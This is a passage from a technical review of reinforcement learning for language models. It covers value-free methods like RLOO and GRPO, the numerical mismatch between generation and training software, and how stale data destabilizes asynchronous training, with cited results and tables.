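Rafailov and colleagues attribute PPO's instability to a missing baseline. The RLHF objective has a known optimal policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then divides by a normalizing term $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. Moving the policy toward this optimum means maximizing

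$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big], \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

This is the usual RLHF objective with $\beta \log Z(x)$ subtracted. The extra term depends only on the prompt, so omitting it doesn't change which policy is best. But it acts as a baseline, a kind of average reward for the reference model's responses, weighted toward the best ones. Rafailov and colleagues call it a soft value function and warn that the gradient could have high variance without it. A learned value model can replace it but may be hard to train. Some earlier work instead subtracted the score of a human-written response, which amounts to a one-sample estimate of the term. DPO needs no baseline because it compares two responses to the same prompt, so any term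 that depends only on the prompt cancels.

The mathematics is sound, but Rafailov and colleagues did not measure the variance in PPO runs. Their argument doesn't require this particular baseline either. In the yes-or-no example, with the reference model equally likely to give either answer and $\beta = 1$, the term equals 10.62 and cuts the noise from 5.25 to 0.06. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Huang and colleagues used, the term rises to 10.97, close to the higher reward, and the noise is 0.23. Using the plain average, 10.5, as the baseline reduces the noise to zero.

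The diagnosis is therefore a good reason to use a baseline, and RL can use one without a learned value model. But it doesn't explain the collapse that Yuan and colleagues studied, which came from biased predictions at individual tokens. An error in a baseline that depends only on the prompt adds noise but no bias. The diagnosis also doesn't explain why a policy exploits a flawed reward model, which would happen even with a perfectly accurate gradient.

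### RL without a value model

REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, treats the whole response as a single action. It weights the gradient of the response's log-probability by the reward minus a simple baseline, such as the average of all rewards so far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

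If four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4, where 2 is the mean of the other three rewards. Lambert explains that leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient stays unbiased.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also uses a group average as its baseline. If the average includes the response's own reward, the advantage in this example is 3, and all four advantages shrink by a quarter. According to Lambert, the main differences from RLOO are that GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

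Removing the value model also saves memory, as the review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out. For four models of seven billion parameters each, memory use would fall from the 252 GB calculated earlier to 140 GB.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods with PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The table gives the percentage of each method's responses that GPT-4 preferred to the reference responses.

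| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat both PPO and DPO in every column. But the PPO result for Llama looks like a failed run, because its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. RLOO also generates four responses per prompt, which lengthens generation, the slowest part of RLHF, unless the developer uses fewer prompts.

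Ahmadian and colleagues think simple methods work because a pre-trained policy concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, which keeps gradient noise manageable. In their PPO runs, reward rose steadily as they raised $\lambda$ to 1, so avoiding bias mattered more than reducing noise.

Yuan and colleagues found a limit to this on long math solutions. Raising the policy's $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 1 cut accuracy from 41.9% to 29.4%, even with a well-trained value model. In the same experiments, GRPO reached 35.8%, far above plain PPO but below the repaired version. A value model can therefore be worth having on long responses if its predictions are good.

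### Dividing the score within a response

RLOO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Other researchers try to work out which parts of the response earned the reward. Chen and colleagues' system deletes a word from one sentence at a time, measures how the reward model's score changes, and uses these changes to divide the score among the sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within set limits.

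They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model using PPO with three random seeds, and tracked how much the PPO objective changed from one measurement to the next. Over the first 1,000 steps, the average change was 0.0113 with a single score per response, 0.0062 when the score was divided only among tokens, 0.0013 when it was divided only among sentences, and 0.0010 when it was divided both ways. They conclude that assigning credit more finely does not always make training steadier, because a score for a whole response contains little information about individual words, and dividing it too finely amplifies the reward model's errors.

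The evidence for this ranking is weak, because the reported spreads (0.013 to 0.034) are larger than the differences between the averages. Ordinary PPO also stayed closest to the reference model late in training, with a KL divergence of 0.0052 compared with 0.0084 for the full method. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, however, the full method's responses beat ordinary PPO's 53% of the time and lost 36.5% of the time, with the rest tied.

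## How do differences between generating and training software destabilize training?

Large RL runs usually generate responses with one program and train on them with another. Given the same weights and text, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to each token, so the policy trains on responses sampled from a slightly different policy. Researchers call this the training-inference mismatch. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, this mismatch alone was enough to make training collapse, even on a single machine. Most of those experiments trained models on math problems with checkable answers, not on human preferences.

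### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Developers usually generate with an engine such as vLLM or SGLang and train with a program such as PyTorch's FSDP or Nvidia's Megatron. Using the training program for both would avoid the mismatch but lose the large speedup of a dedicated generation engine.

Both programs implement the same formulas, but computers round their results, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Most language models use BF16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

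The two programs add numbers in different orders partly because they use different kernels, the GPU routines that carry out individual operations. A generation engine may also switch kernels or divide the work differently as its batch shrinks, so a token's probability can depend on how many other responses the engine is handling. Precision can differ too, because some developers generate with 8-bit numbers to save time and train with 16-bit ones.

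Distributed training can also make the two programs' results differ. Tensor parallelism splits a sum across GPUs, and each GPU adds up its own part before they combine the results. Generation usually runs best with fewer pieces than training, so the two programs group the same numbers differently. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, notes that splitting experts or sequences across GPUs can also change the result, while placing whole layers on different GPUs need not.

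Mixture-of-experts models magnify these differences. Each of their expert layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks the few with the highest scores for each token. If two experts nearly tie for the last place, a rounding error can swap them, sending the token through different weights. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated about 20 million tokens with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang and ran the same text through Megatron. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model (one without experts).

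### How small gaps add up

For a token $y_t$, the gap is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where both programs use the same weights. The gaps add up over a response, and the ratio of the two probabilities for the whole response is $\exp(\sum_t \delta_t)$. A gap of 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 2 over 2,000 tokens, which makes the ratio about 7.4. Random gaps partly cancel. With a typical size of 0.01, they still give a sum with a standard deviation of about 1 over 10,000 tokens, so ratios anywhere from 0.37 to 2.7 are ordinary.

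Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who drew attention to the problem that August, found that in a 32-billion-parameter dense model, vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 while FSDP gave the same tokens a probability of 0.

The policy gradient is correct only if the samples come from the policy whose log-probabilities the program differentiates. Otherwise it is biased, and the bias can grow faster than the response length. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the error that is proportional to the square of the length. This is because mismatched tokens change the context for later tokens, and the errors at all positions add up.

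### Training without the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (ByteDance, 2026) provides the most direct test. It introduces VeXact, a generation engine whose log-probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit. VeXact shares its model code and kernels with the training program and adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The paper compares runs that generated with VeXact to otherwise identical runs that generated with vLLM.

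The first experiment used REINFORCE to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on math problems with 64 H100s. It made one update per batch and omitted clipping, which could have hidden the effect of the software differences. The vLLM run improved until step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on the AIME 2024 math competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact.

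GRPO often makes several updates per batch, so it needs to know how likely each token was when the policy generated it. The training program can recompute that probability, or it can use the one that the generation engine recorded. The researchers tried both with the 1.7-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight H100s:

| Generation engine | Source of the old probability | Training reward |
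|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Identical in both programs | Stays around 0.93 |
| vLLM | Recomputed by FSDP | Falls from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovers, then drops to nearly zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM | Recorded by vLLM | Falls to about 0.4 |

Further runs with two other random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model also favored VeXact.

Recomputing the probability fails because it puts a probability that the sampler never used in the denominator of the importance ratio. This skewed the loss differently for tokens with positive and negative advantages. The KL divergence between the old and updated policies, the usual warning sign, stayed close to that of the VeXact run for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

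Using the recorded probability corrects the denominator, but the gradient still improves the training program's version of the policy, and the improvement may not carry over to the version that generates text. To check whether it does, the researchers recomputed the log-probabilities of earlier responses after each update during the first ten steps of training on grade-school math. With vLLM, 17.3% of tokens moved against their advantage, meaning they became less likely when the update should have made them more likely, or the reverse. No tokens did so with VeXact, which is surprising because all tokens share the same weights and raising one token's probability can lower another's. The test also covered only ten steps.

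### What this means for the complaint about RLHF

These experiments came more than a year after Ethayarajh and colleagues called RLHF unstable in distributed settings. The results apply to RLHF only insofar as it uses the same training loop. An RLHF system that generates with vLLM and trains with Megatron has a mismatch regardless of where its rewards come from, but its responses are usually much shorter. With a steady gap of 0.001 per token, the ratio is 1.46 for a 378-token chat response and 1.05 for one of Huang and colleagues' 53-token summaries. RLHF also normally keeps the KL penalty, unlike much reasoning training. The VeXact comparisons did not use a reward model fitted to human preferences.

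Nor can the mismatch explain why the simplified PPO in the KTO paper was unstable, since it generated nothing during training.

The eight-GPU collapse also shows that the mismatch doesn't require many machines. Large systems are more exposed to it because they depend on fast generation engines and split their models differently for generation and training. This is a plausible mechanism by which distribution could make RLHF less stable, but not a direct test of that claim.

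### Rounding error or learning rate?

Researchers disagree about whether to treat the mismatch as a numerical problem or an optimization problem. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute it to BF16. The older FP16 format also has 16 bits but uses three more of them for precision, so its rounding errors are one-eighth as large. With FP16, the sum above comes to 258 in either order. Switching to FP16 reduced the mismatch over whole responses by a factor of about 24.

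One test compared BF16 and FP16 on 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100%. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another before it collapsed. In FP16, even a plain policy gradient with importance ratios reached about 99%. Training in BF16 and generating in 32-bit precision also prevented the collapse, but generation took nearly three times as long.

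However, FP16 can't represent numbers above about 65,500, and it rounds very small gradients to zero. Training programs therefore multiply the loss by a large factor and divide the gradients by it afterwards. In distributed training, all the workers have to synchronize before each update to check that no number has overflowed. BF16 became standard partly because it avoids these steps.

Zhang and colleagues argue that precision only partly explains the mismatch. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the mismatch surged at about step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. With the same software, cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small, which a fixed numerical error would not explain. They suspect that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects.

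A low learning rate from the start would slow training, so they lower it only after a surge in response length, which they treat as a warning sign. In their runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, long before the collapse. Their scheduler starts at about 1.8 times the step at which this surge occurs and repeatedly halves the learning rate until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. This stabilized both the 4B model and an 8B model. They also report that switching to FP16 did not prevent collapse.

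These findings fit together if the mismatch and the updates reinforce each other. A small gap biases the gradient, the biased update moves the weights, and the gap grows. Ma and colleagues saw this growth in a GRPO run that collapsed at step 60, by which time the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. On this account, VeXact prevents the cycle by removing the initial numerical error, while a lower learning rate slows it. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) identifies another possible cause of the gap's abnormal growth in mixture-of-experts models, which is that credit assigned to the wrong tokens creates a false signal in the training objective.

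Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, examined where the gaps arise. They measured each gap in log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the training program's probability for the token. If $\varepsilon$ is the difference in log-odds between the two programs, the probability ratio is

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

When $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$, the ratio is 2.8 for a token with $p = 0.1$ but only 1.02 for one with $p = 0.99$. The differences in log-odds were about the same size for likely and unlikely tokens. In a dense model they stayed small, as BF16 rounding would predict. Mixture-of-experts models also had rare but very large differences, which became more common when the programs chose different experts in more layers. Rounding therefore explains the typical difference, but many of the extreme ones come from the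 programs routing tokens to different experts.

### Reweighting or rejecting responses

Developers can leave the mismatch in place and correct the gradient for it. The full importance ratio has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response, as the generation engine computes it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same policy as the training program computes it. The left factor measures the mismatch between the two, and the right factor measures how much the policy has changed since sampling. When the training program recomputes the old probability, PPO's clipping limits only the right factor.

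In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the left factor on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using 8-bit generation to make the mismatch large. On-policy training was stable with the factor and quickly collapsed without it.

Correcting each token separately is only approximate. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a response. Separate corrections in effect add up the ratios' deviations from 1, which works only when the total deviation is small. In the example of 2,000 tokens with gaps of 0.001, adding gives a ratio of 3 instead of 7.4.

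With exact ratios, a few huge values can also dominate a batch. Truncated importance sampling, which Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed for this mismatch, caps each token's ratio at a constant $C$. With $C = 2$, a token with a ratio of 5 is weighted by 2 instead. The cap reduces noise but brings back some bias. The correction can also require an extra forward pass to recompute the old probabilities, which takes about a quarter of the training step's computation.

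Other methods discard data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to use tools, and four of their GRPO runs failed, including runs with fully on-policy updates. The standard fixes didn't help. They proposed dropping any response whose overall ratio is too high. That ratio tends to drift further from 1 as responses get longer, so a later version uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which DeepSeek adopted for DeepSeek-V3.2.

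Tests of these corrections have given conflicting results. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, capping token ratios only delayed the collapse, while dropping whole responses prevented it but slowed learning, and accuracy reached 95% instead of 99%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only the token-level cap prevented collapse, and most other corrections ended in a worse collapse than using none. In the VeXact experiments, combining a cap on token ratios with rejection of responses whose mismatch was too large worked best and closely tracked the run without a mismatch. The researchers caution that without such a run for comparison, developers have to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

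Yu and colleagues propose capping the ratio at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $\lambda = 2.3$. The cap is about 3.1 for a token with $p = 0.1$ but only 1.02 for one with $p = 0.99$. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school math and tested them on five math benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent, over three random seeds for each trained model.

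| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Token ratio capped at a constant | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Tokens with extreme ratios dropped | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Responses with extreme ratios dropped | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
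| Cap that depends on probability | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The new cap had the highest average for every model, but some of its leads were no larger than the variation between seeds. FP16 did only slightly better than no correction, unlike in Qi and colleagues' results. Even the uncorrected runs improved on average over the original models, so this experiment measures accuracy in runs that mostly kept working, while Qi and colleagues focused on collapse. A badly chosen cap was far worse than no cap. Lowering the constant cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced Qwen1.5-MoE's average from 31.4% to 8.9%.

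### Replaying the router's choices

For mixture-of-experts models, developers can remove much of the mismatch by recording which experts the generation engine used for each token and making the training program use the same ones. Ma and colleagues call this rollout routing replay. The training program still computes each expert's weight, so the router can still be trained. Replay halved the KL divergence between the programs, bringing it close to that of a dense model.

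With one update per batch, GRPO on a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B collapsed at step 60, and truncated importance sampling delayed the collapse to step 105. With replay, training remained stable for all 180 steps, and the best average score on four math benchmarks rose from 62.2 to 71.8. Replay also raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, from 31.8% to 38.6%.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues found no such gain when they made one update per batch. They point out that replay changes the policy being trained, because it forces tokens through experts that the training program would not have chosen. In their tests, replay was worthwhile only with several updates per batch, when stable training required both replay and clipping. They suggest that Ma and colleagues got a different result because Ma's runs were shorter and used 16-bit numbers for generation. *PR2* (2026) describes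 a related problem, which is that the recorded choices become outdated as training changes the router.

How much replay slows training depends heavily on the software. Ma and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3.45% using verl, the system released from HybridFlow. *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, reports a slowdown of 32% on verl and 1.9% on its own system, which moves the routing data in the background. Replay cut the mismatch by about 38% on both systems but left the reward curves unchanged.

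### Making the two programs match

The most thorough solution is to make both programs compute identical probabilities, as VeXact does. The teams behind vLLM and the training program TorchTitan did this for Qwen3 1.7B in vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*. Identical probabilities are harder to achieve in models with linear attention, which needs less computation than ordinary attention, because generation and training use different algorithms for linear attention. An earlier fix used the generation algorithm for both, but that algorithm processes tokens one after another, so training took two to five times as long.

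IsoExec avoids most of that slowdown. It keeps the order of addition the same even when the two programs split the model across different numbers of GPUs, and it uses a version of linear attention that processes blocks of tokens in parallel but rounds the same way generation does. In Jiang's test with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on eight H100s, generation took 31% longer, policy training took 19% longer, and the average step time rose from 1,225 to 1,534 seconds.

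The reward did not improve noticeably during the 50-step test. The test may have been too short to show a benefit, since the vLLM run in the VeXact study didn't start to fail until step 280. Other runs fail sooner. Jiang cites a report from the AI company Fireworks about training GLM-5.2, in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. When both programs computed identical probabilities, clipping discarded no tokens and training stayed stable.

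## What happens when generation and training run at the same time?

In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate responses while others update the policy. Neither group has to wait for the other, but the responses come from weights that are one or more updates old. The number of updates is called the staleness of the data. Allowing a little staleness usually shortens the run without doing harm. When the data is very stale, PPO and GRPO learn less or collapse unless developers change the algorithm or lower the learning rate.

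### A simple timeline

Suppose one group of GPUs needs 60 seconds to generate a batch of responses, and another group needs 40 seconds to train on it. A synchronous system waits for each update before it starts generating the next batch. An asynchronous system starts generating the next batch immediately with the weights it has. The table gives the start and end of each stage in seconds.

| Batch | Synchronous generation | Synchronous training | Asynchronous generation | Asynchronous training | Asynchronous staleness |
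|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–60 | 60–100 | 0–60 | 60–100 | 0 |
| 2 | 100–160 | 160–200 | 60–120 | 120–160 | 1 |
| 3 | 200–260 | 260–300 | 120–180 | 180–220 | 1 |

Each additional batch takes 60 seconds instead of 100. The second asynchronous batch has a staleness of 1 because its generation began with the original weights, and the policy received one update before training on it.

In this example, overlapping the stages could at most double the speed, and only if they took equally long. A synchronous system can also avoid the idle time by using all its GPUs for generation and then for training. But Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AREAL* that each GPU then gets only a small, inefficient batch. Fully asynchronous systems also avoid waiting for the slowest responses, because the trainer updates the policy as soon as it has enough finished ones.

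Staleness builds up both while a response is being generated and while it waits to be used for training, as *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes. If the policy receives three updates while a long response is being generated and two more while the finished response waits, its staleness is five.

Generation and training can overlap without making the data stale. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline that runs both concurrently but stays strictly on-policy. The next batch still can't start until the weights have been updated on the whole current batch, so a straggler can delay it.

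### How much stale data RLHF tolerates

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote the main study of asynchrony in RLHF itself, *Asynchronous RLHF*. As far as they knew, all earlier published RLHF work was synchronous. So when Ethayarajh and colleagues called distributed RLHF unstable earlier that year, they were probably not referring to staleness caused by asynchrony.

They first measured the effect of stale data without running anything asynchronously. A 410-million-parameter policy was trained to summarize Reddit posts, with a separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model replacing human judges. The policy generated $N$ mini-batches of 512 samples at a time, rather than one before each update, and then trained on them one after another. The first update was therefore on-policy, and the last used data that were $N-1$ updates old. They varied $N$ from 1 to 64 and kept the total at 256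 updates.

PPO's win rate against human-written summaries fell as $N$ rose, although $N=1$ and $N=2$ gave similar results. All the PPO runs followed about the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, so stale data seemed to slow the policy's progress along the curve without making the tradeoff worse.

PPO did best with on-policy data, but both PPO and RLOO deteriorated sharply with stale data. Online DPO, which samples two responses, ranks them with the reward model and applies the DPO loss, deteriorated much less. At $N=4$ it achieved a higher win rate at a lower KL divergence than the other two, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

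Online DPO sampled two responses per prompt, which gave it an advantage over PPO and RLOO, which sampled one. To check whether this explained its tolerance of stale data, Noukhovitch and colleagues also sampled two responses and fine-tuned the policy on the better one. That method also degraded with stale data, so they suggest that online DPO's tolerance may come from contrasting a better response with a worse one. Larger policies also tolerated stale data better, but larger reward models did not help.

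The actual asynchronous runs trained on responses generated only one update earlier. The clearest speed comparison came from a chatbot trained from Llama 3.1 8B with online DPO on eight H100s, one for generation and seven for training. Both versions used vLLM, but in the synchronous one, each group of GPUs sat idle while the other worked. Asynchronous training took 38% less time, and GPT-4o preferred each model's responses to human-written ones 57.2% of the time.

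On grade-school math, asynchronous training of a one-billion-parameter model took 129 minutes instead of 218, and the model solved 52.6% of the test problems instead of 52.2%. Part of the speedup came from better software, because the synchronous version generated text with a training library. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that vLLM was 12 times as fast as that library for a 7B model. They acknowledge that well-optimized synchronous systems would probably beat their setup.

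In the summarization runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the generating GPU was idle half the time. Training sped up further when that GPU generated four responses per prompt and the policy was trained on only the best and worst. The policy reached the same win rate about 2.5 times as fast as in the synchronous run, but with a higher KL divergence from the reference model.

### Systems that never stop generating

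From 2025, developers built much larger asynchronous systems, mostly to train reasoning models on math and code with automatic rewards. AReaL, from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, lets its generating GPUs run continuously. When new weights arrive, the GPUs pause to recompute the KV cache with them, then continue each unfinished response. One response can therefore contain text from several versions of the policy.

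AReaL limits staleness by limiting how many responses the system can request. With $N_r$ for the number of responses so far, $B$ for the batch size, $i$ for the number of updates and $s$ for the maximum staleness, it requires

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_r-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i+s$$

With batches of 512, ten completed updates and a maximum staleness of $s = 4$, the system can request up to 7,680 responses in total. Training has used 5,120 of them, so at most 2,560 are in progress or waiting. Setting $s$ to zero makes the system synchronous. Fu and colleagues set $s$ to 4 for code and 8 for math.

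They also changed PPO's clipping. Suppose an old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10, recent updates have raised it to 0.14, and the advantage is positive. Ordinary PPO stops rewarding increases at 0.12, so this token no longer contributes to the gradient. Clipping around such an old policy holds back a policy that has already improved. AReaL instead clips around the policy just before the current update, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, and corrects separately for the older policy that generated the token, $\pi_{\text{behav}}$:

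$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\min\big(uA,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big), \qquad u=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

In the example, the token's advantage is multiplied by 1.4, and its probability can rise to 0.168 before clipping takes effect. Fu and colleagues report training up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs, with equal or better accuracy.

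When generation and training run at the same time, it is harder to separate the effects of stale weights from those of the numerical mismatch between the generation and training software. Doing so requires the probability the training software would assign to each token under the old weights, but as *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out, the system may no longer have those weights.

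*LlamaRL* (2025), which describes Meta's system, reports a speedup of up to 10.7 times over a system like DeepSpeed-Chat for a policy with 405 billion parameters. Asynchrony was only one of the differences between the two systems. LlamaRL also splits the model differently for generation, can generate at lower numerical precision, and copies weights directly between GPUs. It can update terabyte-scale models across thousands of GPUs in about two seconds, whereas OpenRLHF needed nearly two minutes for a model with 70 billion parameters.

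*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Meituan's system, avoids mixing policy versions within a response by keeping several versions running on different GPUs. A long response can finish under the weights it started with while new responses use the latest ones. The long response's KV cache stays valid, and the system can move the response to another GPU without recomputing anything. The system retires the oldest version only after all its responses have gone to the trainer, which limits staleness.

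On 128 GPUs, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as a synchronous version of the same software when training a 32-billion-parameter model. It was only 1.11 times as fast as a system that interrupts and resumes responses. In production on 4,096 processors, it generated math responses 3.6 times as fast as Meituan's synchronous system. The speedup depends on a scheduler that moves work and GPUs between the model versions running at once. When the researchers turned it off, generation with a 560-billion-parameter model took 2.3 times as long as in the synchronous system.

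In a 100-step comparison, DORA's reward stayed close to that of synchronous training, while two other asynchronous methods ended with lower rewards. One of them resumed interrupted responses under new weights, and Hu, Liu and colleagues argue that mixing weight versions within a response can harm learning. This can't fully explain the lower rewards, because the other method used complete responses from a policy just one update old.

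### How staleness and learning rate cause collapse

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) examines how much staleness ordinary GRPO can tolerate without special corrections. Song, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters on 7,500 competition math problems. The generating GPUs received new weights once every 8, 16 or 32 updates, so staleness rose from zero to 7, 15 or 31 and then reset. For each interval, they tried four constant learning rates.

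The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed. Both models gave the same results.

| Updates between weight transfers | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | Rate $2\times10^{-7}$ | Rate $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

The highest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the interval. Doubling the interval from 8 to 16 halves the highest stable rate in the table, from $2\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-7}$. At an interval of 32, further runs were stable at $8\times10^{-8}$. The interval multiplied by the rate was at most $2.56\times10^{-6}$ in every stable run and at least $3.2\times10^{-6}$ in every run that collapsed.

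This makes sense because staleness is measured in updates, regardless of how far each one moves the policy. Thirty-two updates at half the learning rate move the policy about as far from the one that generated the data as 16 updates at the full rate. The gradient can become more biased as that distance grows.

Among the runs that collapsed, only the learning rate affected the timing. The number of updates before collapse multiplied by the learning rate was $3.2\times10^{-5}$ in every case. At an interval of 32, cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. A developer who stopped the second run at update 200 could easily have thought it was stable, especially since unstable runs often improve before they fail.

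Song and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which stale gradients keep pushing the policy in the direction it has already moved. The optimizer rescales the gradients, so each update moves the policy by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. The policy leaves the region where the gradient is reliable after moving a fixed distance, which takes ten times as many updates at a tenth of the learning rate. If the product of the interval and the learning rate is small enough, the push is too weak to sustain the drift. If lowering the rate had only delayed the failure, the run at $8\times10^{-8}$ would have collapsed at update 400, but it was still stable after about 1,400.

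The agreement in the table is exact partly because the researchers could date a collapse only to a weight transfer. Most settings also had only one random seed, although three seeds gave the same collapse times for the 3B model at an interval of 32. Qwen3-8B, tested at an interval of 16 on other math problems, followed the same timing rule but took twice as long to collapse at each rate that failed.

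### When a few responses dominate the update

Importance ratios can correct for staleness, but as with the numerical mismatch, a few responses can end up with enormous ratios. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The effective sample size measures how many responses really count in a batch of $B$ with weights $w_i$:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{(w_1+w_2+\cdots+w_B)^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2+\cdots+w_B^2}$$

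If eight responses have equal weights, the effective sample size is 8. If seven have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 20, the effective sample size is $27^2/407$, or about 1.8. The gradient is then about as noisy as one computed from two responses.

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on math with data up to ten updates old. The effective sample size fell first. Then the KL divergence between the generating and training policies rose sharply and accuracy dropped, even though the researchers had capped each response's ratio at 8.

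The method scales the learning rate with the square root of the effective sample size, so if the effective sample size falls to a ninth of its normal on-policy level, the learning rate falls to a third of its normal value. It also uses a baseline that gives more weight to responses with large ratios and large gradients, since these add the most noise. Computing the baseline made each step 19% longer in one test.

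They ran their experiments on PipelineRL, which keeps generating while new weights arrive, so a single response can also contain tokens from more than one policy version. The table compares their method with synchronous training.

| Test | Maximum staleness | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, asynchronous | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown arithmetic | 10 | 143.2 | 89.6 | 38.4% | 41.9% |
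| MATH-500 | 10 | 134.4 | 92.8 | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 420.2 | 168.9 | 26.7% | 27.8% |

In the last result, the asynchronous run was 2.5 times as fast overall, but it also took fewer steps, 220 instead of 300. Per step, it was about 1.8 times as fast.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that training remained stable and matched the synchronous run even with data up to 128 updates old. This was a stress test, because allowing data to be more than 10 updates old gave no further gain in speed. They tested only dense models, and mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive to old data because staleness can also change which experts process a token.

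### Speed against stability

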